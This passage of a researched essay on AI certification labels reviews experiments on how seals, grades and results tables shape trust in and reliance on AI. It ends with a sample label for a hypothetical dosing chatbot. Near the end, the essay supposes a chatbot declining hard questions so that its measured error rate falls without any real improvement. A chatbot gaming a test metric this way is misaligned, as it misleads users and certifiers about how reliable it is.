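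Drug trials report averages too, and AI is in some respects easier to test than drugs. Examiners can put thousands of questions to a chatbot in a day without risking anyone's health, and can repeat the test after every update. If the chatbot recommends no harmful doses in answer to 3,000 randomly chosen questions, examiners can be about 95% confident that it would do so for fewer than 1 in 1,000 such questions. The main expense is paying pharmacists to establish the right answers, which can be reused until medical advice changes. The chatbot's makers could learn the questions, so examiners would have to keep many of them secret.

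### Whether good procedures prevent harm

Defenders of procedural certificates can argue that procedures handle updates better than test results do. A test result applies to the version tested, whereas a company with a sound procedure for testing every update protects users of versions that no outside examiner has seen. For example, a firm rule about when to stop a launch could have kept OpenAI from releasing the update it later withdrew.

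Evidence from other industries gives this reply some support. *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?* (Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel, 2024) studied American workplaces certified under OHSAS 18001, a standard for managing workers' safety that resembles ISO/IEC 42001 in form. Workplaces with fewer injuries were more likely to seek the certificate, the opposite of what happened with TRUSTe, so the certificate was a sign of a safer workplace. Certification also apparently made workplaces safer, since injuries and illnesses afterwards were about 20% lower than the researchers would otherwise have expected.

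Workplace injuries, however, are easier to notice than bad doses recommended by a chatbot. When a new procedure fails, a manager soon finds out because an employee is hurt, while a chatbot company may never hear from a patient who took too much. A management system that works well in a factory could therefore work badly in a company that rarely learns of its failures.

The benefit of a safety procedure can depend on whether people carry it out properly, as surgical checklists show. Haynes and colleagues (2009) introduced a safety checklist at eight hospitals in different countries, and the death rate after operations fell from 1.5% to 0.8%. After Ontario told its hospitals to use such checklists, Urbach and colleagues (2014) found that the rate went from 0.71% to 0.65%, a difference that chance could explain, although the hospitals reported using the checklists in nearly all operations. Some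 surgical teams may have ticked the boxes without doing the checks. Ontario's hospitals also had fewer deaths to prevent. An auditor who looked only at completed checklists could not have told which teams had done the checks.

The evidence on AI assessments so far concerns their ability to find problems. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) proposes an assessment method covering both how a system is built and its outcomes, and reports testing it in two cases. The method identified problems that the organisations could then fix. Two cases cannot show that certified companies' products harm fewer people. Showing that would require comparing error rates at certified and uncertified companies over time.

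Some supporters of AI certification offer Energy Star, the American label for efficient appliances, as a model. NTIA quotes the programme's own estimate that it has helped prevent 4 billion metric tons of greenhouse gas emissions since 1992. But Energy Star certifies how much energy a product uses, which a laboratory can measure, so its success is little evidence that certifying procedures works. Its history also shows the risk of relying on paperwork. In 2010 government investigators applied for the label for 20 products that did not exist, and 15 received it, including a gasoline-powered alarm clock. The programme then began to require tests by approved laboratories.

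An auditor of AI could combine the two approaches without testing everything. If a company records that it tests its chatbot on 5,000 dosage questions before each update, the auditor could pick 100 of them at random, put them to the version now on sale and have a pharmacist mark the answers. A company that filled in the forms without running the tests would struggle to pass.

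## What certification labels do to trust and reliance in experiments

Most AI certificates are based on procedures or documents, so a user who sees one learns little about how often the product is wrong. Since 2023, several researchers have tested whether people trust certified AI more anyway. Most measured only what people said, but a few also recorded their behavior.

The researchers decided which systems carried a label, so the certified systems in these experiments were no better than the uncertified ones. This makes it easy to see whether people respond to a label, but the experiments can't show whether people are right to respond to it.

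Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) point out in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* that researchers often judge trust calibration by general trust ratings, without evidence of how well the system performs. In their study, 418 people in the UK assessed skin lesions with an AI system's help, and the design separated participants' expectations of the system from their experience with it. The same separation is useful for studying certificates, because a label changes only what people expect.

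### The first studies

*Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (Scharowski, Benk and colleagues, 2023) reports interviews with 12 people and a survey of 302 Swiss adults, a sample matched to the census by age and gender. The study used the Digital Trust Label, a real Swiss label for digital services with 35 criteria on security, data protection, reliability and fair treatment of users. Each survey participant picked one high-stakes use of AI (medical diagnosis, hiring or loan approval) and one low-stakes use (music, route planning or price comparison). Participants rated both systems from 0 to 100, learned about the label, and then rated both again, assuming each had earned it.

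| What people rated | Before the label | With the label |
|---|---|---|
| Trust, high stakes | 49.4 | 58.5 |
| Willingness to use, high stakes | 52.9 | 61.3 |
| Trust, low stakes | 66.7 | 73.3 |
| Willingness to use, low stakes | 71.5 | 76.1 |

By the usual standards of psychology, these are small to medium effects. They may be overestimates, because no control group rated the systems twice without seeing a label. Between the two ratings, participants answered questions about how important each criterion was and whether a label would make them more likely to accept an AI's decision. Someone who has just said that it would may feel obliged to rate the systems higher the second time.

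People trusted an AI more with decisions like diagnoses and loans after they saw the label, even though it did not cover whether the AI's decisions were right. Its reliability criteria concern such things as keeping the service running. One interviewee wanted a criterion to show that an AI had been "99% correct", and others warned that a label without accuracy figures could lead to "blind trust". People misunderstood other terms on the label too. Only 2 of the 12 interviewees understood "fair user interaction" as the label's designers did, compared with 11 for security.

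In a preregistered online experiment, Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues (2024, *In seal we trust?*) found that seals generally did not affect people's trust in AI systems. Trust did rise among participants who trusted the institution that issued the seal, which could mean that people extend their trust in the issuer to the systems it certifies. But the researchers could not randomly assign people to trust an institution, and those who do may differ from the rest in other ways.

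Dorsch and Deroy (2024), in *The impact of labeling automotive AI as "trustworthy" or "reliable"*, compared two one-word labels. They gave 478 people guidelines for either "trustworthy AI" or "reliable AI", which they attributed to experts. Participants then read about AI that helps drivers plan a route, park and steer. The choice of word made no significant difference to how much they blamed the AI for a poor outcome, how confident they would feel driving with it, or how much they trusted such systems in general.

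Participants who read "trustworthy" did expect the AI to be easier to use and rated it as more benevolent. These were two of 13 comparisons, so the differences may be due to chance. The study also had no group without a label, and nobody told participants that an outsider had checked the cars. It therefore shows that one favourable adjective works about as well as another, but little about certification.

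### Bigger effects, and a cost to unlabelled rivals

de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Black Boxes*, ran three experiments with imaginary AI systems. In the first two, participants imagined applying for a job at a company that used a program called MyJob to decide whom to interview. Some saw a label for trustworthy AI, with an explanation of what it meant, and others saw none. The second experiment added a fuller label that listed seven principles of trustworthy AI drawn up by an expert group for the European Commission. The third used only this fuller label and compared hiring and university admissions with music and television recommendations.

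The table gives the rise in people's ratings, on scales from 1 to 7.

| Experiment | Participants | Label | Trust in the system's competence | Intention to use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 128 | Simple | +0.95 | +1.10 |
| 2 | 232 | Simple | +2.06 | +2.21 |
| 2 | 232 | With seven principles | +2.63 | +2.46 |
| 3 | 846 | With seven principles | +0.79 | +0.64 |

The simple label had about twice the effect in the second experiment as in the first, although both used the same scenario and recruited people through social media and direct messages. The average age in both samples was about 28. The third experiment is a better guide because it was much larger and its participants resembled the UK population in age, gender and ethnicity. If one person were picked at random from each of its groups, there would be about a 68% chance that the one who had seen the label trusted the system's competence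 more.

People can infer more from a label than it certifies. De Almeida and colleagues also measured "affective trust," using statements such as "MyJob cares about my well-being." In the third experiment, the label raised affective trust by 0.94 points, at least as much as it raised trust in the system's competence. A panel of experts can check a hiring program against published criteria, but the program does not care about anyone. The higher benevolence rating in the car study, if it was not a fluke, would be a similar mistake.

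The third experiment also tested how a label affects products that lack one. All participants read that some AI systems had earned a certificate. One group then rated a labelled system followed by an unlabelled one, while the other rated two unlabelled systems. The first group had less trust in the second system's competence (3.92 compared with 4.21) and less intention to use it (3.03 compared with 3.32).

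Whether that fall is a mistake depends on how strict the test is and which makers apply. Participants also read that each unlabelled system "has not received a certification label", which made the absence hard to miss. Few real products carry such a notice, so the effect on shoppers may be smaller.

Intention to use is also a strange measure for a hiring program, because employers choose the program and applicants have to accept it or look for another job. In this respect the participants resembled the people Knowles and Richards describe, who are subject to AI without choosing it.

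### A certificate for a financial adviser

A more demanding test is whether people entrust more money to a certified system. Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025), in *Formal verification for roboadvisors*, asked 520 people in Germany to imagine they had inherited €100,000 and could let an adviser invest as much of it as they liked. Three groups had an automated adviser called FinBot. The first read nothing about quality checks. The second read that TÜV, a German inspection body best known for testing cars, had certified FinBot. The third read that a mathematical proof guaranteed that FinBot worked correctly. A fourth group had a certified human adviser.

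| Adviser | Trust (1 to 5) | Average sum invested | Median sum invested |
|---|---|---|---|
| FinBot, no information on checks | 3.16 | €51,673 | €50,000 |
| FinBot, certified | 3.06 | €54,454 | €50,000 |
| FinBot, mathematically proven | 3.04 | €56,020 | €65,000 |
| Certified human | 3.27 | €59,696 | €62,500 |

Trust did not differ significantly between the three versions of FinBot, and neither did the sums invested, by either of the tests used. Tausch and colleagues emphasise that the median investment was €15,000 higher for the proven FinBot, and suggest that seals may affect behaviour without people realising it. For the certificate, the sums varied so widely that the true effect could plausibly be anything from about €5,000 less to €10,000 more. The experiment therefore gives no good evidence that behaviour and stated trust responded differently to the checks, though it cannot rule this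 out.

Across all participants, those who trusted their adviser more did invest more. Trust accounted for about a quarter of the variation in the sums, a closer link than Spillner and colleagues found between stated trust and how often people followed an AI's predictions. But the inheritance and the losses were hypothetical, and nobody's pay depended on the result, so choosing a sum on a questionnaire may be closer to stating an attitude than to investing real savings.

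Participants then read how their investment had done after five years. Half read that it had gained 10% a year and half that it had lost 3% a year. The reported return had a far larger effect than any certificate or proof. People who read about a gain rated the adviser's dependability at 4.91 on a scale from 1 to 7, while those who read about a loss rated it at 3.42, even though the text named market conditions as one cause of the result. One five-year return is weak evidence about an adviser. A mathematical proof could be much stronger evidence about the property it covers, but participants largely ignored the proof.

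### Before and after using a certified system

The experiment closest to real use is *Certified But Imperfect*, which Magdalena Wischnewski and three colleagues presented in April 2026 at CHI, a conference on human-computer interaction. Its 644 online participants used an AI system to identify bacterial infestations. The researchers varied both whether the system had a certificate and whether it was reliable, so some participants used a certified system that often failed. OwnYourAI's summary for businesses, also titled *Certified But Imperfect*, gives the main results.

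Before they used the system, people with a certified one trusted it more (3.53 compared with 3.19) and reported less vigilance (3.67 compared with 3.87). The scale runs from 1 to 5 if the study used Wischnewski's own questionnaire. The lower vigilance supports the critics' prediction that certification makes users less careful, but the effect was small, and people were reporting how watchful they were before they had any answers to check. OwnYourAI describes the fall in vigilance as 5.2%, but that does not mean that people would check 5.2% fewer answers.

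Once people had used the system, certification no longer directly affected their trust or vigilance. The system's reliability was the strongest predictor of both. People had apparently replaced their impression from the certificate with their own experience. Critics ask whether marks change reliance once people use the product, and this result favors defenders of certification because it suggests that an undeserved boost to trust can wear off.

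The certificate did have an effect when the system was unreliable. A certified system that performed badly fell further short of people's expectations than an uncertified one, and that disappointment lowered trust. Psychologists call this gap between what people expect and what they experience an expectation violation.

Trust can fall more steeply without ending lower. If trust in both unreliable systems finished at 2.5, it would have fallen by 1.03 points for the certified system and 0.69 for the uncertified one, but people would be equally wary of both. OwnYourAI does not give the final averages. It describes the damage as an indirect effect, so the certified system may have finished slightly lower. A maker of bad products would then gain customers' trust from a certificate at first and lose more of it later, provided that customers discovered the products were bad.

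In the investment experiment, a failed investment did not clearly hurt trust in the certified FinBot more than in the others. That fits the same explanation, since the TÜV certificate had not raised people's trust and so they had no extra reason to be disappointed.

### Following correct advice and wrong advice

The study also found that when the system was unreliable, people with a certificate followed its correct advice significantly more often than people without one. OwnYourAI presents this as an improvement in appropriate reliance, meaning that people follow good advice and reject bad advice. But it doesn't report how often people followed wrong advice, so it is unclear whether the certificate improved their decisions or made them worse.

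To measure relative AI reliance, researchers have a person answer alone, then see the AI's advice and answer again. Relative AI reliance is how often the person switches to the AI's answer when their first answer was wrong and the AI was right. Relative self-reliance is how often the person keeps their first answer when it was right and the AI was wrong. Someone who always followed the AI's advice would get a perfect score for relative AI reliance and zero for relative self-reliance.

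Suppose a user and an unreliable system disagree on 100 images. The system is right on 40 of them and the user on 60.

| Situation | Correct advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Images the user finally gets right |
|---|---|---|---|
| No certificate | 50% | 50% | 50 |
| Certificate makes users accept more correct advice only | 60% | 50% | 54 |
| Certificate makes users accept more advice of both kinds | 60% | 60% | 48 |

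Relative AI reliance rises from 50% to 60% with either kind of certificate. Users get four more images right if they accept more of only the correct advice, but two fewer if they defer more overall.

More likely, people deferred to the system more in general. A certificate applies to the whole system and doesn't show which images it has misread, so it probably wouldn't directly help anyone pick out the correct advice. Similarly, according to a talk at the Origen Workshop, telling people how accurate a system is changes how much they rely on it overall but does not help them tell its correct outputs from its incorrect ones. Certification might still have helped indirectly, for instance by keeping people from dismissing the system after its first mistake, so that they went on considering each piece of advice on its merits.

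Deferring more to the system helps whenever it is right more often than the user in the cases where they disagree. This can be true even of an unreliable system if its users are beginners. If the system in the example were right about 60 of the disputed images and the user about 40, accepting 60% of all its advice instead of 50% would raise the user's score from 50 to 52.

Trust and reliance also moved in different directions. People were more disappointed when a certified system failed, which lowered their trust, yet they had accepted more of its correct advice. The timing may explain this. People rated their trust at the end, but they may have done most of their extra deferring early on, before the mistakes piled up. Counting accepted advice image by image would show whether they did.

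### Why the studies disagree

The results differ more than one would expect from experiments on much the same question.

| Study | Label | Stated trust | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scharowski and colleagues | Swiss Digital Trust Label | Up 7 to 9 points out of 100 | None reported |
| Wischnewski and colleagues | Seals of trust | No general change | None reported |
| Dorsch and Deroy | "Trustworthy" instead of "reliable" | No general change | None reported |
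| de Almeida and colleagues, third experiment | Label from an expert foundation | Up 0.8 points on a scale from 1 to 7 | None reported |
| Tausch and colleagues | TÜV certificate | No significant change | No significant change in imaginary money invested |
| *Certified But Imperfect* | Certificate | Up 0.34 points before use, no direct effect afterwards | More correct advice followed if the system was unreliable |

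Wischnewski, whose work on seals and trust in AI is described in RC Trust's *Dr. Magdalena Wischnewski*, took part in three of these studies, and their results differed. The disagreement is therefore not between rival research groups. Each label was either present or absent, so bad grades don't explain the disagreement either. Pfeuffer tested graded labels instead, in *The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products*.

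The issuer probably explains part of it. In the 2024 experiment, seals worked only for people who trusted the institution behind them. In a second study from the 2026 conference, which OwnYourAI also summarises, ordinary users preferred independent issuers and distrusted private companies in that role. De Almeida and colleagues told participants that a specialised foundation had awarded the label after experts checked the system, which should have suited such users. But a trusted issuer is evidently not enough, since a certificate from TÜV, one of the best-known inspection bodies in Germany, did not help FinBot.

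It is harder to tell whether familiarity with a label matters. Tausch and colleagues mention a 2008 study in which web seals did not raise trust, perhaps because people did not know or understand them. De Almeida and colleagues concede that their label was new to everyone, yet it had the largest effects of all. Neither team asked participants whether they had noticed the certificate, so some participants in the FinBot study may have overlooked it.

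The evidence conflicts on whether labels have a larger effect when the stakes are high. In the Swiss survey, labels raised trust more for high-stakes uses than for low-stakes ones, but in the third experiment by de Almeida and colleagues, the effect of labels did not differ significantly with the stakes. The Swiss participants initially trusted AI much less with high-stakes decisions, so their trust had more room to rise. They also chose their own scenarios, so the high-stakes and low-stakes ratings may differ for reasons other than the stakes.

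Wischnewski and colleagues suggested in 2024 that labels stop raising trust once people already trust a system enough. That could explain the Swiss result, but it does not seem to explain why FinBot's certificate failed. Without a label, trust in FinBot was 54% of the way up its scale. In the British experiment, where the label worked, trust in the competence of the unlabelled systems was also about 54% of the way up. The comparison is rough because the two experiments asked different questions.

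The description of FinBot's certificate included an unusual caveat, that certification "does not ensure that FinBot functions correctly". This may have kept participants from reading more into the certificate than it covered, which the Swiss participants apparently did. But the caveat cannot be the whole explanation, because the proven FinBot was promised to function correctly and people still did not trust it more.

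A better explanation is that a label affects trust most when people know little else about the product, and loses influence as they learn more. In the experiments by de Almeida and colleagues, participants read a short description, saw the label and answered questions about trust almost at once, so the label was the main thing they knew about the product. People who used FinBot also went through a simulated interview about their finances, studied a portfolio and decided how much to invest before they rated FinBot. In *Certified But Imperfect*, the certificate mattered before people had used the system but hardly affected their trust afterwards.

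That would also make short experiments with imaginary products a poor guide to familiar ones. Most people considering a well-known chatbot have already used it, read about it or heard about it from friends. A new certificate might change their opinion less than one changed the British participants' opinion of MyJob. It could matter more for an unfamiliar medical app, when users have little information besides the label.

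### When users cannot see the errors

In both experiments that measured trust after use, participants found out how well the system had done. The researchers told investors whether they had made money, and people who worked with an unreliable bacteria system could evidently tell that it was unreliable. The man who asks a chatbot about his seventh medicine gets no such feedback. He, Bharos and Gadiraju (2024) observe in *To Err Is AI!* that it is hard to judge whether a particular piece of AI advice is trustworthy, especially without feedback on how the system performs.

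Suppose a certified chatbot gets 5% of doses wrong. A user who learned the right answer after every question would have a 64% chance of seeing at least one error in 20 questions. A user who noticed only one in 20 of the errors would need about 400 questions for the same chance. At one question a week, that would take nearly eight years, and the company would have replaced the model many times by then.

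Experience with a product may also mislead people about how much to trust it. Trust rose after a successful investment, even though participants knew that the market had contributed. A patient who feels no worse after taking a dose that a chatbot suggested may likewise count the advice as a success, whether or not the dose was right. After a year of this, he might trust a faulty chatbot more than he did when he first saw its certificate.

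Lower vigilance would make this worse. If the man phones a pharmacist about one answer in 10, he will discover on average one wrong dose in every 200 answers. If the certificate leads him to phone about only one in 20, he will discover one in every 400, so he will take longer to find out that the certificate misled him. *Certified But Imperfect* found only a small fall in stated vigilance, which does not show that people would cut their checks by nearly half, but even a small cut would delay the discovery a little.

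People also have to see an unreliable certified system fail before they become disappointed and trust it less. A certificate on software that writes computer code is fairly safe in this respect, because users soon notice when the code doesn't run. People often don't notice a wrong dose so quickly. Strict certification therefore matters most for products whose users are least able to correct a mistaken first impression.

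None of this proves that a certificate would make the man take more wrong doses. The initial rise in trust in *Certified But Imperfect* was modest, and participants chose between their own judgement and the AI's, whereas he has no dose in mind and his alternative is to ask a pharmacist. A closer test would give people no feedback, let them pay a small sum to check any answer with an expert, and count how often they did so with and without a certificate.

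## Whether a label can inform instead of reassure

Most certificates in those experiments gave a verdict without the evidence behind it. People who read that TÜV had certified FinBot did not learn how well its advice had turned out for anyone else. On the third view of marks, that omission is the main problem. A label can help people rely on a product the right amount if it states what the examiner tested, how well the product did and where the result stops applying. People should then rely on the product more for questions it handles well and less for others, whereas a bare seal gives them no reason to treat questions differently.

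### Trial results in a table

Some of the best evidence for this view comes from medicine. Schwartz and Woloshin, who surveyed the public about drug approval, also developed the drug facts box, a one-page table that compares trial results for people who took a drug and people who did not.

*The Drug Facts Box* (Schwartz and Woloshin, 2013) gives the example of Abilify, which the FDA approved as an extra treatment for adults whose depression persists on an antidepressant. After six weeks, patients who added Abilify had improved by 3 points more, on a 60-point scale, than patients who added a placebo. An additional 11% had a clinically important improvement, but an additional 21% developed akathisia, a severe restlessness that makes it hard to keep still. Patients would differ on whether that benefit is worth the risk, but the magazine advert for the drug contained neither figure.

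A box can also show how little an approval may mean. *Navigating the Prescription Drug Information System* reproduces one for aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug that the FDA approved in 2021. The box reports that in the drug's two main trials combined, patients on the drug did not do meaningfully better in memory, reasoning or functioning than those on a placebo. It also gives the rates of serious harms, including swelling or bleeding in the brain.

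In a randomised trial with 231 people, 68% of those who saw adverts with drug facts boxes chose the better of two heartburn drugs, compared with 31% of those who saw standard adverts. Dartmouth Medicine reports that 70% of the first group judged the benefit correctly, compared with 8% of the second. In another trial, of a drug that prevents disease, the figures were 72% and 9%, and 65% of those without a box overestimated the benefit at least tenfold. The boxes in the heartburn trial helped people choose the better drug, which an approval mark on both drugs could not have done.

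One reason for such overestimates is that adverts often give a true relative reduction without the starting figure. Schwartz and Woloshin cite an advert for Lipitor, a cholesterol drug, which claimed that it "cuts the risk of stroke by nearly half". The risk over four years fell from 2.8% to 1.5%, so the drug prevented a stroke in about one of every 77 people who took it. Similarly, customers can't tell how much an AI company's claim of "half as many errors" matters without knowing the error rate it is compared with.

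These trials have limits. Researchers put the table in front of participants, who were choosing drugs for hypothetical complaints. Schwartz and Woloshin, who invented the box, declared a conflict of interest as co-founders and shareholders of a company called Informulary. Congress and the FDA's own advisory committee had asked the agency to consider the box, but it said it needed another three to five years to decide.

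A drug facts box also needs results to report. Schwartz and Woloshin took them mainly from the FDA's reviews, which always include the main trial data. Many AI certificates could not include a similar table, because the examiner never counted the product's errors.

### Grades

A grade is simpler than a table and can still show that one product is worse than another. In *Instilling (Dis-)Trust in AI Products*, Pfeuffer (2025) showed 102 people imaginary smart fridges and voice assistants, first without a label and then with labels that rated their data security and privacy as low, intermediate or high. Higher ratings raised trust and lowered anxiety. Labels with text produced more trust than traffic-light symbols, but people said they would pay a larger premium for a better rating when it appeared as a traffic light.

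In 2026 Pfeuffer repeated the test with 100 people and a traffic-light label that summed up seven criteria for trustworthy AI from the European Commission. Trust, acceptance and intention to use the product all rose with the grade. Advertising slogans made no difference, with or without a label. The grade mattered more to people who knew more about AI. They trusted products with a green label more, and those with a red label less, than other participants did.

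In both experiments, people trusted an unlabelled product about as much as one with the middle grade. Pfeuffer calls this a bias, though the middle is a sensible guess for someone who knows nothing about a product. If labels were voluntary, that guess would be too high, because makers who expected a red light would leave the label off and unlabelled products would be worse than average. A compulsory grade avoids this problem and, unlike a yes-or-no certificate, can lower trust below its starting level.

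Neither experiment shows that grades calibrate trust, because the products were imaginary and had no true quality for the grades to match. In the 2026 study, Pfeuffer paired grades with products at random and deliberately did not say what a product had to do to earn a green light, but people still followed the colours. A three-level traffic light therefore still gives a verdict without explaining it, and its value depends on how well the grades track quality.

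Combining several qualities into one grade can hide the quality that matters. Fischer and colleagues showed their interviewees prototype labels for two programs that recognise what is in a picture. The first had an overall grade of A and got 63% of the images right, while the second had a C and got 81% right. The overall grade also took into account speed and energy use, and the first program was faster and used only 37% as much energy per image. A buyer who cared about accuracy and looked only at the letter would have picked the wrong program. The labels also showed the separate scores, so a careful reader could avoid this mistake. If a health chatbot's grade averaged the accuracy of its doses with its privacy, a good privacy score could make up for bad doses.

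### A market with good and bad AI systems

In the experiment behind *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market*, Erlei and colleagues recorded what people did when their pay depended on it, whereas the drug and grading studies recorded what people thought or said they would choose. Each of the 330 participants made 30 decisions about whether a skin image showed cancer, whether to approve a loan and whether a hotel review was genuine. They could make each decision themselves or hand it to one of ten simulated AI systems. They earned £0.10 for every correct decision and found out each time whether the decision was correct.

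Each participant had ten systems, of which three, six or nine were bad, but wasn't told how many. The good systems were designed to be right 90% of the time and the bad ones 15%, which is far worse than guessing. Some participants saw only the systems' names, while others also saw an accuracy score for each system. Every good system had a high score, but so did a third of the bad ones, to represent products that do well in tests and badly in use. A final group of 30 people, who each had nine bad systems and one good one, also saw a rating of the data behind each system, which let them identify the good one with certainty.

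The second and third columns of the table follow from this design. For comparison, earlier studies suggested that people working alone would get about 55% of the decisions right.

| Bad systems out of 10 | A system picked at random is right | A system picked from those with high scores is right | Extra correct decisions out of 10 when people saw the scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 68% | 81% | 1.2 |
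| 6 | 45% | 65% | 0.8 |
| 9 | 23% | 34% | 0.3 (could be chance) |

Accuracy scores helped considerably unless nearly all the systems were bad. People who saw scores did about as well with six bad systems as with three. They did this by picking better systems, and they handed over no more decisions than people who saw only names.

People did not learn from the scores when to use AI and when to decide for themselves. Across the groups with and without scores, people handed over 60% of decisions when three systems were bad, although someone of average ability would have done better handing over every decision. They handed over 33% when nine were bad, although even a system with a high score was then less reliable than their own judgement. They also overestimated the number of bad systems when there were few and underestimated it when there were many, and their guesses did not significantly improve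 with practice.

That second mistake matters for any label that carries a score. When nine systems were bad, three of the four high-scoring systems were among them. Someone who assumed that only half the systems were bad would have given a high-scoring one a 75% chance of being good, when the real chance was 25%. The score was an accurate test result but a misleading guide to how well the system would work in use. A label therefore needs to show how closely the test resembled the way people use the product.

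The group with full information almost always avoided the bad systems, but handed over only 57.7% of their decisions to a system that was right 90% of the time. As a result, they made about five fewer correct decisions out of 30 than they could have. Erlei and colleagues mention overconfidence, a wish to stay in control and lingering distrust as possible reasons. They also mention dislike of risk, but this is a poor explanation. People earned a fixed sum for each correct decision and nothing otherwise, so a cautious person had as much reason as anyone to prefer a 90% chance to a 55% chance. The group was small and the sums were tiny, so people may have handed over less because they enjoyed the puzzles. Even so, the result is a reason not to assume that people will rely on a product to the right degree once they know how good it is.

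### Telling people where a system fails

Ventura and colleagues tested whether people judge an AI system better if they learn about its weaknesses first. Each participant saw 15 pictures of skin lesions, along with the system's score for how likely the lesion was to be melanoma, a score for how reliable that prediction was, and a map of the areas that influenced the prediction. Before starting, participants read one of five introductions to the system. The most candid one showed that rotating, blurring or brightening a picture of the same lesion could greatly change the prediction.

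People who learned of this weakness rated individual predictions somewhat differently from those who had the shortest introduction. The researchers assessed calibration by comparing the ratings with six measures of the system's quality. After adjusting for differences such as people's general tendency to trust AI, they found that the two groups' calibration differed on three of the six measures for trust and on four for estimated accuracy. The warning did not reliably change people's general trust in the system, as measured by a questionnaire. Whether the examples in an introduction showed confident or unconfident predictions also made no difference.

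The set of pictures a person saw accounted for about 31% of the variation in how well calibrated their trust in the predictions was, compared with about 3% for the introduction. Ventura and colleagues conclude that experience matters more than information, but some of that gap may come from how calibration is calculated. If everyone trusted every prediction at 70%, someone who happened to see 11 correct predictions out of 15 would look well calibrated and someone who saw 8 would not, even if neither had noticed how accurate the predictions were. The set of pictures accounted for only about 6% of the variation in the trust ratings themselves, which suggests that people noticed the differences in accuracy between sets much less than the 31% implies.

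People's calibration did not improve over the 15 pictures, but they never found out which predictions were right, so they had little to learn from. The man with seven medicines gets no such feedback either. The study recorded only judgements, so it cannot show whether anyone would have acted on a prediction they should have ignored.

A warning is easier to use if it refers to something users know about themselves. A man who takes seven medicines and whose doctor has told him his kidneys are weak could apply a limit that mentioned either fact. A limit given as a kidney function number would be less useful to him, because he may not know his number. A warning about photos that are slightly too bright is also hard to use, because someone looking at a photo of a mole may not notice the problem.

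### What people want from a label and its issuer

OwnYourAI's *Certified AI System = Trustworthy?* summarises 2026 interviews with 15 AI experts and 15 ordinary users. Both groups preferred independent certifiers to private companies. The ordinary users saw certification as a clear sign that they could trust a system, while the experts wanted to know how rigorous the process was. To prevent fake certificates, the experts suggested technical measures such as cryptographic labels, and the ordinary users wanted strict laws and penalties.

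Ordinary users and experts also differed about when to repeat the checks. Users preferred a check every year, and experts preferred one after each update. Checking after each update suits chatbots better, because companies update them often. But an ordinary user who sees this year's date on a certificate will probably assume that the certificate is still valid.

For AI that supports doctors, the experts wanted certifiers to test the human and the AI together. The same could apply to patients. A chatbot that recommends harmful doses slightly more often, but reliably persuades people to phone a pharmacist, might lead to fewer overdoses than a more accurate one that doesn't. Testing the chatbots alone would wrongly rank the more accurate one as safer.

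The 16 people Fischer and colleagues interviewed liked labels because they could take in the main facts quickly without technical expertise. But some misunderstood parts of the prototype labels or worried that they were too technical. The Lamarr Institute's *AI Labels*, an account of the same project, says that labels could help users, managers, customers, experts and developers. These groups know very different amounts about AI, so a single label is unlikely to suit them all. One solution is a short label with a code, like the one on the prototypes, that leads to the full results.

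Preferences are useful for designing a label but, as with approval of the COVID-19 vaccine, weak evidence of what people will do.

### Why an informative label might still fail

The most obvious objection is that people ignore detail. *The Effectiveness of Nonprescription Drug Labels in the United States* (Catlin and Brass, 2018) reviews research on the Drug Facts Label, a standard panel on American over-the-counter medicines that is separate from the drug facts box. The review found that people understand the label poorly when they have to combine several pieces of information, and that it is hard to adapt for older people or those who struggle to read. The man with seven medicines is 74 and would have to combine facts about his age, his kidneys and each drug.

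People can read simple tables. In one of the studies that Schwartz and Woloshin describe, 97% of 203 people could read percentages from the part of the box about benefits. Another 274 people saw a full box with nine rows and, on average, answered four in five questions correctly. But these people had agreed to take part in a study, and someone with a new prescription may not look at the label at all. A chatbot has an advantage over a medicine packet here because it can show the relevant line of its label when someone asks about a dose. Pharmacists and journalists can also read the full results and warn people about a bad product, which protects those who never look at the label.

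Detail can make a label more reassuring without making it more informative. De Almeida and colleagues tested a simple label and a fuller one, and the fuller one raised trust more, though neither showed how often the program was right. Extra detail can help people judge how much to rely on a program only if it includes the program's results.

Another objection is that makers will game whatever the label measures. Erlei and colleagues cite evidence that public report cards on American health care led providers to select their patients by risk. A chatbot could do something similar by declining hard questions. Suppose it answers 1,000 questions and recommends a harmful dose in 50 of its answers, 40 of them to the 200 hardest questions. If it declines those 200, its error rate falls from 5% to 1.25% (10 in 800), although it has not improved on any question. Declining may well be the safest response,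 since it sends people to a pharmacist, but the label should give the number of refusals along with the error rate so that customers can see what the chatbot is doing. It also matters whether disclosure is compulsory. Erlei and colleagues note that makers of healthier foods tend to publish nutrition information and others often don't, whereas compulsory labels expose the less healthy products too.

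Warnings could also make people rely on a product too little, as the black triangle on European medicines may do. Even without a warning, the fully informed people in the market experiment relied too little on a system that was right 90% of the time. How much this matters depends on what people do instead. If the man distrusts a correct dose, phoning a pharmacist takes only a few minutes, but if he has no pharmacist to call and guesses, he may do worse than if he had trusted the chatbot. A general warning that "AI can make mistakes" is especially likely to make people rely on a chatbot too little, because it applies equally to the questions the chatbot answers well and those it answers badly. A warning about particular uses gives people a reason to be careful only with those uses.

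### A label for an imaginary health chatbot

Suppose a chatbot called DoseHelper has a logo that reads "Certified safe AI". A more informative label could look like this, with invented figures.

| Line | What the label says | Evidence that the line would help |
|---|---|---|
| Tested for | Doses of 200 common medicines for adults who take no more than three | Indirect. Short explanations of what evidence was missing improved some choices between drugs |
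| Not tested for | Anyone who takes four or more medicines or has kidney disease | Weak. A warning shifted some judgements in the study by Ventura and colleagues, who did not test reliance |
| Result | Out of 3,000 questions, it declined 300 and gave a harmful dose in 27 of its 2,700 answers (1%). The average for similar chatbots was 3% | The strongest. Figures improved choices in the trials described by Schwartz and Woloshin and in the market built by Erlei and colleagues |
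| Version | 3.2 only | No direct evidence that users would check it |
| Examiner | A laboratory that the regulator picked at random and paid from a common fund | Gujarat's reforms, which included both measures, made audits more honest. People say they prefer independent certifiers, but there is no direct evidence that naming one calibrates reliance |
| Expires | At the next update, or on 30 June 2027 at the latest | No direct evidence. Experts in the interviews wanted a new check after each update |

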